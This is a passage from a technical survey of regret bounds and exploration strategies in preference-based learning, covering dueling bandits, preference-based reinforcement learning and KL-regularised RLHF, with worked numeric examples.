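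If $b$ wins, the estimates move to 0.574 for $a$ and 0.745 for $b$, and $b$ becomes the favourite. If $a$ wins, they move to 0.611 for $a$ and 0.291 for $b$, and the optimistic rewards become 0.710 and 0.700. A single loss is therefore enough to put $b$'s optimistic reward below $a$'s, although under the challenger rule the learner would keep testing $b$ for a while. When no challenger scores higher than the favourite, the learner pairs the favourite with itself, which adds no regret if the favourite is the best response.

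### Three ways to choose the pair

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave what they describe as the first regret guarantees for this problem with possibly infinite sets of options. Their simpler algorithm, MaxInP (short for maximum informative pair), first discards every response that some other response beats even under an optimistic estimate. The plausible winners that remain are the responses $y$ with

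$$\langle\hat\theta_t,\phi(x_t,y)-\phi(x_t,y')\rangle + R_t\,\|\phi(x_t,y)-\phi(x_t,y')\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } y'.$$

MaxInP then picks the pair of these with the greatest uncertainty. In the example, $c$ drops out because even its optimistic score against $a$ is negative (−0.593 + 0.100 = −0.493), so MaxInP compares $a$ with $b$.

The challenger rule in step 4 is a simplified form of CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues. Before it picks the first response, CoLSTIM adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, in proportion to that response's uncertainty. Its guarantee still holds when the noise is arbitrarily small. The first choice can then be almost greedy, because the exploration comes from the optimistic choice of challenger.

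Di and colleagues treat the two responses symmetrically and choose both at once, as the pair that maximises

$$\langle\hat\theta_t,\phi(x_t,y)+\phi(x_t,y')\rangle + R_t\,\|\phi(x_t,y)-\phi(x_t,y')\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}.$$

All three rules select $a$ and $b$ for comparison in the example. They no longer all select the same pair if we add a fourth response $b'$ that has its own feature and the same record as $b$, three wins in four comparisons with $c$. The uncertainty about $b$ against $b'$ is $\sqrt{1/5+1/5} = 0.632$, the highest of any pair.

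| Rule | Pair in the example | Pair after adding $b'$ | Regret in the round is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain plausible pair | $a$, $b$ | $b$, $b'$ | $2R_tu_t$ |
| Strongest challenger | $a$, $b$ | $a$, and $b$ or $b'$ | $1.5R_tu_t$ |
| Joint score | $a$, $b$ | $b$, $b'$ | $R_tu_t$ |

Here $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the chosen pair. The last column comes from the proofs of Di and colleagues. It can't be used to rank the rules, because the rules choose pairs with different $u_t$.

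Simulations don't settle the ranking either. Saha and Gopalan found that MaxInP beat three older dueling algorithms with 10 features and 50 options. At the same size, Bengs and colleagues found it only slightly better than choosing pairs at random and far behind CoLSTIM, but they had to guess MaxInP's settings because Saha had not reported hers. When Di and colleagues tuned the radius of every algorithm, the gap shrank to a slight edge for the challenger and joint rules, so tuning seems to matter more than the choice of rule. They suggest that MaxInP lags because it chooses pairs only by their uncertainty, while the other rules always include a response with the highest estimated reward. The case with $b'$ shows that the joint rule doesn't always do so. MaxInP also took much longer to choose pairs in the experiments by Bengs and colleagues, about 155 to 165 seconds per run compared with about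 7 for CoLSTIM.

### Why regret stays small

Regret in these papers usually averages over the two responses shown. Writing $\phi_t$ and $\phi'_t$ for their features and $\phi^*_t$ for those of the best response to $x_t$, the regret of round $t$ is

$$r_t = \langle\theta^*,\phi^*_t\rangle - \tfrac12\langle\theta^*,\phi_t+\phi'_t\rangle.$$

This setting has no KL penalty, and adding one changes the regret rates. Saha and Gopalan show that, for bounded rewards, measuring regret by the lost probability of winning a comparison instead of by lost reward changes the total only by constant factors.

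The proof for the challenger rule assumes that the confidence ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ in every round, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Any true reward difference is then within $R_t$ times its uncertainty of the estimate. Splitting the regret and replacing $\theta^*$ by $\hat\theta_t$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
2r_t &= 2\langle\theta^*,\phi^*_t-\phi_t\rangle + \langle\theta^*,\phi_t-\phi'_t\rangle\\
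&\le 2\langle\hat\theta_t,\phi^*_t-\phi_t\rangle + 2R_t\|\phi^*_t-\phi_t\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} + \langle\hat\theta_t,\phi_t-\phi'_t\rangle + R_tu_t\\
&\le \langle\hat\theta_t,\phi^*_t-\phi'_t\rangle + 2R_t\|\phi^*_t-\phi_t\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} + R_tu_t\\
&\le 3R_tu_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because the first response has the highest estimated reward, so $\langle\hat\theta_t,\phi^*_t-\phi_t\rangle$ is at most zero and the proof can drop one of its two copies. The last line uses optimism. The learner could have chosen the best response as the challenger, so the challenger it did choose must have an optimistic score at least as high. The proof can therefore replace the uncertainty about the best response, which the learner can't identify, with the uncertainty about the pair the learner compares.

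This last step fails under greedy choice, because a learner that compares $a$ with itself in every round has $u_t = 0$ but still has positive regret if $b$ is better.

It remains to add up the rounds. For feature differences of length at most 1 and $\lambda\ge1$, no $u_t$ exceeds 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the elliptical potential lemma then give

$$\sum_{t=1}^T r_t \;\le\; 1.5\,R_T\sum_{t=1}^T u_t \;\le\; 1.5\,R_T\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2} \;\le\; 1.5\,R_T\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

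The radius $R_T$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}/\kappa$, so total regret is of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius and the other from the lemma.

The constants are again large. With two features, $B = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound stays above the trivial limit of 1 per round until about round 27,000. It shows how regret grows in the long run but gives very little information about a learner's first few thousand comparisons.

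### The number of comparisons needed

If the prompts all come from the same distribution, a selection rule picked at random from those used in the $T$ rounds has an expected loss equal to the average regret, here of order $d/(\kappa\sqrt T)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$T \approx \frac{d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2},$$

or roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons if $\kappa$ is held fixed and constants and logarithms are left out. For 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is 10,000. For the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B it is about 1.7 billion, more than a thousand times the 1.5 million open-source pairs that Meta started from for Llama 2. The guarantee removes the dependence on $10^{470}$ possible responses, but at this scale the number of features becomes a serious obstacle of its own.

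### Lower bounds

A lower bound on regret shows that no algorithm can keep its regret below a certain level on every problem in a class. Saha and Gopalan prove one of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for $K$ responses per prompt and $T\ge d^2$, by turning an ordinary linear bandit into a dueling one. In the ordinary bandit, the learner sees a reward with Gumbel noise for each option it plays. The difference between two independent draws of this noise follows the logistic distribution, so if the learner plays two options in turn and records only which reward was higher, the record follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A low-regret dueling algorithm would therefore give a low-regret algorithm for the ordinary bandit, and Chu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the regret of any such algorithm in 2011.

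Bengs and colleagues prove lower bounds directly for weak regret, a more lenient measure that counts only the better of the two responses. Their bound is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ when each feature vector has length at most 1, and of order $d\sqrt T$ when each entry is at most 1 in size, so that the length can reach $\sqrt d$. Counting only the better response therefore doesn't improve the worst-case rate. Di and colleagues describe the $d\sqrt T$ bound as the case of exponentially many responses. The optimistic algorithms therefore achieve the right order in the general setting, $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and $\kappa$. With few responses, there is a gap of $\sqrt d$ between their upper bounds and the lower bound. None of these lower bounds contains the factor $1/\kappa$, so they leave open whether the regret must include this factor.

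### Closing the gap with stages

Saha and Gopalan close the $\sqrt d$ gap with a second algorithm, Sta'D (stagewise adaptive duel), whose regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}/\kappa$. In every round, it works through stages with increasingly strict accuracy targets ($1/2$, then $1/4$, and so on).

- If the error bound for some remaining pair exceeds the stage's target, the learner compares that pair and adds the outcome to the data of this stage alone.
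- If every remaining pair meets the target, the learner drops the responses whose estimates trail the best one by more than the target, and moves to the next stage.
- If every remaining pair is accurate to within $1/\sqrt T$, it plays the favourite against its strongest challenger.

Within a stage, the choice of pairs depends on their uncertainty and on data from other stages, never on outcomes from the same stage. The outcomes are therefore independent given the pairs. The error in one fixed direction is then an average of independent noise, so the error bound for one pair has no $\sqrt d$ factor. Extending the bound to all $K$ responses at once adds a factor of only $\sqrt{\log K}$.

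This looks promising even for text. With $K = 10^{470}$ responses and $d = 4{,}096$ features, $\log K$ is about 1,082 and $\sqrt{d\log K}$ is about 2,100, roughly half of $d$. But the learner would have to go through all the responses one by one, and the theorem requires an initial period of random comparisons. For features of length at most 1, that period must last at least $16d^3/\kappa^4$ comparisons, which is over 4 million for 10 features because $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4. Bengs's group left staged algorithms out of its simulations because they tend to perform poorly there.

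Di and colleagues combine stages with their joint rule in an algorithm called VACDB, which also takes account of how noisy the judgements are. It gives a smaller weight to a comparison the more uncertain the pair, and sets the confidence radius from the observed prediction errors, so that consistent judges lead to a smaller exploration bonus. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the judge's choice in round $t$, the leading term of its regret is

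$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2}.$$

VACDB had the lowest average regret in a simulation with 5 features, 32 options and 4,000 rounds. On crowd workers' judgments of which of two historical events came first, drawn from a set of 100 events, it overtook MaxInP after about 2,500 rounds.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adapting to the variance helps less than the formula suggests. The variance of a choice equals the slope of the sigmoid at that point, so judgements with little noise also mean a small $\kappa$. If judges agreed 98% of the time on every pair, the leading term would be about $7.1\,d\sqrt T$, compared with about $26\,d\sqrt T$ for a bound that ignored the variance. For evenly split judges, both bounds give $2\,d\sqrt T$. Adapting to the variance therefore removes only part of the extra regret caused by one-sided preferences. Di's group describe a limiting case in which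 judges never err and regret is only of order $d$, but the model excludes it because a sigmoid reaches certainty only at infinite reward differences.

### Thompson sampling

A learner can also explore with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. It maintains a probability distribution over weight vectors, draws one at random, and chooses the response that is best under that draw. The draws vary most along the directions that have been tested least, so an uncertain response sometimes ranks first.

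If we approximate the distribution in the example by a normal one, with the slope-weighted uncertainties (0.204 for $a$ and 0.718 for $b$) as standard deviations, about 45% of draws favour $b$ and nearly all the others favour $a$. With two independent draws per round, the learner compares $a$ with $b$ in about half the rounds. In the other half it compares a response with itself and learns nothing.

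Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a regret guarantee. Plain Thompson sampling isn't enough for the proof: Tong Zhang had shown in 2022 that its worst-case regret in linear bandits is higher than necessary. His remedy, the "Feel-Good" term, makes weight vectors that promise high rewards more likely. In the dueling version, the learner draws the weights for its first response from

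$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; p_0(\theta)\exp\Big(\eta\,\ell_{t-1}(\theta) + \mu\sum_{i<t}\max_y\langle\theta,\phi(x_i,y)-\phi(x_i,y'_i)\rangle\Big),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior distribution, $\ell_{t-1}$ is the log-likelihood of past comparisons, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ are positive weights. The sum is large for a $\theta$ under which some response would have beaten the old opponents $y'_i$ by a wide margin. For the second response the learner makes an independent draw, with $y_i$ in place of $y'_i$. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives plain Thompson sampling.

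Optimism thus comes from the distribution, and choosing the pair needs no exploration bonus. Because the two responses are independent given the past, the proof avoids a term that would mix their errors. Expected regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, the same as for MaxInP and CoLSTIM. Li and colleagues add that this order is optimal in the worst case, citing a 2021 lower bound by Saha.

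With infinitely many responses, the algorithm is more practical than MaxInP or CoLSTIM because each choice only requires maximising one linear function. MaxInP has to work out a set of plausible winners, and CoLSTIM has to perturb the reward of every response. The hard step is drawing $\theta$, because its distribution has no simple form. The learner has to approximate it, for example with Langevin Monte Carlo, which takes many small gradient steps with added noise. In simulations on synthetic data, the algorithm had much lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB.

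### Asking for a label only when it helps

All of these algorithms request a label in every round, even when they can predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) introduces APPO (active proximal policy optimization), which can skip the request. APPO draws one response at random as a baseline and finds the response with the highest optimistic advantage over it. If the uncertainty of this pair is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, APPO plays the pair without requesting a label. Otherwise it redraws the non-baseline response from its current policy, requests a label, and shifts the policy towards responses with a high optimistic advantage. With a threshold of 0.4 in the example, APPO would stop requesting labels for $a$ and $b$ after two comparisons, when the uncertainty is 0.385.

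The analysis assumes that, for every prompt, the reward of any suboptimal response is at least $\Delta>0$ below the best. Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ to about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Since the radius is about $\sqrt d$, the error bound for any pair below the threshold is then smaller than $\Delta$, so the response with the highest optimistic advantage must be the best one. Rounds without a label therefore add no regret. The potential lemma limits the rounds above the threshold to about $d/\Gamma^2$, so the learner needs about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels and has a total regret of about $d^2/\Delta$, neither of which grows with $T$.

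The condition is demanding because a language model can produce two responses that differ only by a comma, which makes $\Delta$ close to zero. With 10 features and $\Delta = 0.01$, the label bound is a million, and the regret bound improves on $d\sqrt T$ only after a million rounds. The learner also has to know $\Delta$ in advance. Ji's group propose finding it by trying a range of values, but each trial would use labels. Their definition of regret leaves out the baseline response, which the learner draws at random even in late rounds, so the guarantee suits a system that shows users only the other response.

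ADPO, a version of this method for language models, collects labels only for pairs where the model is unsure and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. In 2024 it matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose the prompt as well as the pair of responses. Developers usually have a pool of prompts and a fixed labelling budget. At each step, active preference optimisation (APO) searches the whole pool, requests a label for the prompt and pair with the greatest slope-weighted uncertainty, and refits. After $T$ labels, it averages all its estimates of $\theta$ and outputs the policy that is greedy for the average. The loss on the worst prompt shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. APO ignores estimated reward when choosing pairs, so it would use some labels on poor responses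 like $c$ that an optimistic learner rules out.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their construction, each of $N$ prompts has two responses, and the better one's reward is always higher by $\alpha/2$. The feature difference is $(1,0)$ for all but one prompt and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ for the remaining one, and the true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. A learner that has seen only the common prompts, with the better response winning every time, estimates $\alpha(1,0)$ and ranks the remaining prompt's responses incorrectly. With $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ and $T$ labels, this happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$, or 98% for 10,000 labels and a million prompts. APO would select the remaining prompt by its second query, because the common prompts don't test the second feature.

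The failure occurs only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, the judges almost never err, and a policy is scored by its worst prompt. In the example with a million prompts, the loss is 13.8 on the worst prompt but about 0.00001 when averaged over all of them.

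## Optimism when feedback compares whole sequences of actions

In the algorithms so far, the learner chooses exactly what the judge will read. When a judge instead picks the better of a robot's two complete attempts to clear a table, the robot has less control, because it chooses one movement at a time and a glass may slide or fall. The learner then has to find out how the environment responds as well as what people want.

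### What a comparison of two attempts reveals

Theorists model such an environment as a Markov decision process. At each of $H$ steps the learner sees a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, and these two determine the probabilities of the next state. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ records one attempt. If the reward of each step is linear in known features, the features add up along the trajectory:

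$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^H \phi(s_h,a_h), \qquad P(\tau\succ\tau') = \sigma\big(\langle\theta^*,\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\rangle\big).$$

The judge gives one bit of feedback for each pair of trajectories and no reward for individual steps. If every trajectory so far combined a careful grip with a fast swing, the learner can't tell from the comparisons which one the judge liked. This matters only if some other policy would use one without the other, in which case the learner has to try such a policy to find out.

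The learner chooses policies, and each policy produces random trajectories. A policy's expected reward is $\langle\theta^*,\phi(\pi)\rangle$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is its average trajectory feature vector. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute $\phi(\pi)$ and treat each policy as one arm of a dueling bandit. Otherwise it must estimate $\phi(\pi)$ as well as $\theta^*$, and errors in the estimated transitions can make a good policy look bad. Optimism must then account for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions.

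In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimistic learner adds a bonus to each unfamiliar action and finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, a method called dynamic programming. This method doesn't directly apply when feedback compares whole trajectories, because a trajectory's uncertainty is the length of the sum of its steps' feature vectors, which can be much smaller than the sum of their lengths. For example, suppose $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(101,5)$, as in the earlier example, and a trajectory has two steps with features $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each step alone has uncertainty 0.447, but the features sum to zero, so the trajectory has no uncertainty. Step-by-step bonuses would still total 0.894, even though the learner already knows the trajectory's reward.

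### Searching over sets of policies

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, avoid the problem by working with whole policies. Their algorithm, LPbRL, applies the MaxInP rule to policies, playing the most uncertain pair of plausible winners. The learner plans with average features but the judge sees two sampled trajectories, so the proof bounds the gap between the two corresponding covariance matrices. This adds a term of order $BW\sqrt d$ to the confidence radius, where $B$ and $W$ bound the lengths of $\phi(\tau)$ and $\theta^*$. With known transitions, regret is of order $(1/\kappa + BW)\,d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, regardless of the number of states.

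For unknown transitions, they assume $S$ states and $A$ actions and count visits. An action that the learner has taken $N$ times in a state gets a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Let $b_t(\pi)$ be the expected total of these bonuses when $\pi$ runs in the estimated environment, and $\hat\phi(\pi)$ the expected features there. A policy stays plausible if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

$$\langle\hat\theta_t,\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\rangle + \gamma_t\|\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} + b_t(\pi)+b_t(\pi') \ge 0,$$

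where $\gamma_t$ is a confidence radius that allows for errors in the estimated features. The learner plays the plausible pair with the most combined uncertainty about rewards and transitions. The regret theorem gives

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$$

up to logarithms. (The abstract gives a smaller bound that leaves out $1/\kappa$.) With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 0.1$, the first term is $100\sqrt T$ and the last is $10{,}000\sqrt T$ before its horizon factor, so nearly all the regret comes from learning the transitions.

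*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does without a reward function. It assumes that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other, and that the transitions and the win probabilities belong to known function classes. Its algorithm, PbOP (preference-based optimistic planning), fits both by least squares. The bonus is the largest disagreement between functions that still fit the data. Standard methods test a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state. Those values are unavailable when rewards are hidden, so PbOP uses, for each state and action, the value function on which the plausible models disagree most.

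If the transitions are a mixture of known models with $d_P$ unknown weights, and win probabilities are linear in $d_T$ features, PbOP's regret is of order $(d_P\sqrt H + d_T)\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $(d_P+d_T)\sqrt T$, so the two bounds differ by at most a factor of order $\sqrt H$. But they measure regret in lost win probability, and assuming linear win probabilities excludes the Bradley–Terry model. For Bradley–Terry preferences, their bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest, which brings a factor of order $1/\kappa$ back into the regret bound.

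Neither algorithm is practical, because each has to search the set of all policies. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the step. Pacchiano's group also allow trajectory features that are not sums over steps, in which case the best policy may depend on the whole history, so the set of policies to search is even larger.

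### Random noise in place of a bonus

One way around the search is to reuse algorithms designed for observed rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this works with little or no extra data if the algorithm tolerates small reward errors. Their learner compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed policy. This works for finding a good final policy, but people see a trajectory from the fixed policy in every round. If that policy's expected reward is 1 below the best, dueling regret, which averages the regret of the two trajectories, grows by at least 1/2 per round. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, show that a naive conversion of reward-based algorithms fails to give sublinear dueling regret, and construct one that succeeds for a large class of optimistic algorithms.

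Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, keep regret small and the computation manageable in linear Markov decision processes. In these, the transition probabilities are linear in the same features as the reward, so the expected future reward after an action is linear too. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, fits $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then draws a random weight vector

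$$\tilde\theta \sim \mathcal N(\hat\theta,\,s^2\Sigma^{-1}),$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise. The learner can treat $\langle\tilde\theta,\phi(s_h,a_h)\rangle$ as an ordinary reward for one step, so dynamic programming works again. Over a trajectory the noise adds up to $\langle\tilde\theta-\hat\theta,\phi(\tau)\rangle$, whose standard deviation is $s\|\phi(\tau)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, exactly proportional to the trajectory's uncertainty. In the two-step example the noise cancels, as it should.

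The algorithm adds similar noise to its estimates of future reward, and assumes the highest possible future reward for actions it has barely tried. The proof only requires the resulting value to be optimistic with some constant probability in each round. The second trajectory comes from the previous round's policy, so it is independent of the current noise. The proof depends on this independence, which also helps the learner avoid comparing near-identical trajectories once its policy is almost deterministic.

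PR-LSVI requests a label only if two random draws of the weights disagree about the pair by more than a threshold $\varepsilon_q$ on average. Writing $\gamma = \sqrt{1/\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ now bounds the length of $\theta^*$, the guarantees up to logarithms are

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_q T\sqrt d + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt T + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \text{labels}\;\lesssim\;\frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\varepsilon_q^2}.$$

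A threshold of $T^{-1/2}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ but may require a label in every round. Raising the threshold to $T^{-1/4}$ increases regret to order $T^{3/4}$ and reduces the number of labels to order $\sqrt T$. A 2023 lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues implies that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off scales with $T$.

Running time is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the number of actions, but the regret bound is very loose. With 10 features and 10 steps, the term that doesn't depend on $T$ exceeds $10^{14}$ even without its hidden constants. The learner can lose at most 20 per round, so the bound is vacuous for at least the first $10^{13}$ rounds. For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun draw the rewards and transitions from a posterior distribution, assuming that the learner can sample from it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explores by randomisation,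 and relies on an oracle for planning that may or may not use a model of the environment.

### Exploring first and asking people afterwards

These algorithms need a judge available while they learn. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from feedback collection, using a four-stage algorithm called REGIME.

1. It learns the transitions by acting in the environment without any feedback.
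2. It selects pairs of policies one after another, each time the pair whose expected feature difference is most uncertain. This needs no labels.
3. It runs these policies and sends all the trajectory pairs to people at once.
4. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for it.

To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, REGIME needs on the order of $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ labels, times a horizon factor of $H^5$. This number does not depend on the number of states or actions, because REGIME learns the transitions without labels. In an environment with finitely many states, it needs on the order of $(S^2Ad + d^2/\kappa^2)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectory pairs, leaving out horizon factors. LPbRL needs about as many pairs and a label for each. With the numbers used above, that is $10^8/\varepsilon^2$ labels for LPbRL and $10^4/\varepsilon^2$ for REGIME.

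A version of REGIME for linear Markov decision processes explores with the uncertainty bonus as its only reward, so it is optimistic only about transitions. It needs about $d^6/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, regardless of the number of states. Selecting the policy pairs still takes a lot of computation, and Wu and Sun point out that standard dynamic programming can't do it. REGIME also has no regret guarantee, and it collects labels for poor trajectories that it could have ruled out using early answers. However, many people can answer in parallel without waiting for the robot, and the same trajectories can be used to learn several different rewards.

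Zhan and colleagues also consider asking people to compare two actions in a single state, assuming that they judge each action by the reward the best policy could still obtain after it. The smallest slope then depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose, instead of on the reward of a whole trajectory. If trajectory rewards reach 10, $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000, but if no single wrong action loses more than 1, it is about 5. The label bound contains the square of $1/\kappa$, so comparing actions could require far fewer labels. However, people must be able to foresee the consequences of an action under the best policy.

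### Kernel environments and unreliable judges

The linear model of transitions is restrictive. Lee and Oh showed in 2023 that the number of features it needs can grow with the number of states. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the finite feature vector by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are and corresponds to possibly infinitely many features. Their algorithm, PROSTO, fits the reward by regularised logistic regression and explores with random noise from a Gaussian process. For the Matérn family of kernels, its regret is of order

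$$T^{\,1-\frac{(p-1)^2}{2p(p+1)}}$$

up to logarithms, where $p>1$ is larger for smoother functions. At $p = 2$ this is about $T^{0.92}$, and halving the average loss takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons. At $p = 5$ it takes about 13 times as many, and for very smooth functions the factor approaches the 4 of the linear case. The result establishes that learning is possible in these environments, but for rough functions the rate is too slow to be useful.

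The algorithms compare as follows, leaving out logarithms and horizon factors. The row for PR-LSVI uses the threshold $T^{-1/2}$ and gives the leading term.

| Algorithm | Environment | Guarantee | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | Finite, unknown transitions | Regret $d\sqrt T/\kappa + S\sqrt{AdT}$ | One per round | Search over all policies |
| PbOP | Linear mixture, linear win probabilities | Regret $(d_P+d_T)\sqrt T$ in win probability | One per round | Search over all policies |
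| PR-LSVI | Linear | Regret $d^3\gamma\sqrt T$ | At most one per round | Polynomial |
| REGIME | Any with a method for learning transitions | Final policy within $\varepsilon$ | $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Search over pairs of policies |
| PROSTO | Matérn kernel | Regret between $\sqrt T$ and $T$, depending on smoothness | One per round | Polynomial in $T$ |

Unknown transitions also make wrong labels more harmful. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies judges whose choice probabilities deviate from the model by a limited total amount. The judges' errors change which policies the learner runs, which changes the states it visits and the data it collects about the transitions. The analysis has to control this indirect effect even though the environment itself is uncorrupted.

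### Text generation as a single action

For a language model, Kausik and colleagues take a token as the action and the text so far as the state. Appending a token has only one possible result, which the learner knows in advance, so the transition bonus is zero and each response corresponds to exactly one trajectory from the prompt. A theorist can therefore treat the whole response as one action, which reduces the problem to a contextual dueling bandit with regret of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$. The learner doesn't need to know how much each token contributed to the reward, because it only has to rank complete responses. For these reasons, most theory about language models works with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and ignores individual tokens. Finding the best response among some $10^{470}$ is still a hard computational problem.

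In a conversation, the user's reply is also part of the next state, and the model can't know it in advance. Suppose a direct answer is worth 0.6, while a clarifying question is worth 0.2 but leads to a reply that allows an answer worth 1. Judges who compare single responses prefer the direct answer 60% of the time, while judges who compare whole conversations prefer the one with the clarifying question 65% of the time. A bandit learner that settles on the direct answer has zero bandit regret, but it earns 0.6 less per conversation than it would by asking the question. Treating each turn as a new prompt doesn't fix this, because bandit regret is measured only on the prompts that occurred, not on better ones that a different earlier response would have led to.

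Tool use again requires the learner to explore transitions, because a search engine's results or a program's output depend on an environment that the model doesn't fully know. Feedback along the way is more valuable in long tasks. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks when every digit so far is correct. With six digits and ten options each, a learner that finds out only whether the lock opened may need a million attempts, while reliable clicks reduce that to at most 60. They mention writing a proof with feedback on its correctness as a similar task.

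Their framework also allows for a judge whose reaction changes during the interaction, such as a reader who gradually loses confidence that a text will make sense. They call such hidden conditions partially observed reward states. If judges give feedback at $p$ points in each trajectory, the optimistic algorithms have regret of order $(\mathrm{poly}(H,S,A) + p\sqrt{d_Ed_C})\sqrt T$, where $d_E$ is an eluder dimension and $d_C$ measures the size of the reward class. Treating the entire history as the state would replace the polynomial with a term exponential in $H$.

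## Optimism with a penalty for leaving the reference model

The dueling algorithms look for the single best response to each prompt, and their regret leaves out the KL penalty. Developers train with this penalty, which makes their target the Gibbs policy $\pi^*$, a policy that spreads probability over many responses. The learner must therefore choose two policies to draw responses from, instead of two responses. With the penalty, small errors in the estimated reward also add much less regret, so in the long run regret grows as a power of $\log T$ rather than on the order of $\sqrt T$.

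### A main policy and an enhancer

In Xiong and colleagues' method, the main policy is the one the developer will eventually release, and the second policy, called the enhancer, provides informative opponents for it. The learner works through $T$ batches of $m$ prompts each and takes five steps in batch $t$.

1. It fits $\hat\theta_t$ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, and takes as its main policy $\pi_t$ the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward.
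2. It measures how uncertain any other policy $\pi$ is relative to the main one,
$$U_t(\pi) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \|\phi(x_i,\pi)-\phi(x_i,\pi_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}},$$
where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the responses that $\pi$ gives to $x$.
3. It keeps only the policies for which $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) \le R_t\,U_t(\pi)$, with the KL divergence averaged over the prompts.
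4. Among these, it takes the policy with the largest $U_t$ as the enhancer $\pi'_t$.
5. For each prompt it draws one response from each policy and asks a judge to compare them.

After the last batch, the learner uses a validation set to select the best of its main policies. Here the sum over past comparisons in the matrix $\Sigma_t$ is divided by $m$. The radius $R_t$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)/(\kappa^2m)}$, so it shrinks as the batch size $m$ grows.

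The left side of the condition in step 3 is the penalty for moving away from the main policy. The right side is the benefit, measured by a bound on how wrong the estimated reward difference between the two policies could be. In the earlier example with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, if the reference model gives each probability 1/3, $\beta = 0.1$ and the radius is again 1, the main policy produces $a$ 71% of the time, $b$ 29% and $c$ 0.2%. A policy that always answers $b$ has a penalty of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.32, so it meets the condition. One that always answers $c$ has a penalty of 0.63 and an uncertainty of 0.15, so it doesn't. The enhancer therefore answers $b$ almost every time. If $\beta$ were 1, always answering $b$ would have a penalty of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.28, so the enhancer would have to stay closer to the main policy.

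The optimal policy always passes this test when the confidence ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$. Because $\pi^*$ is at least as good as $\pi_t$, and $\pi_t$ is optimal for the estimated reward,

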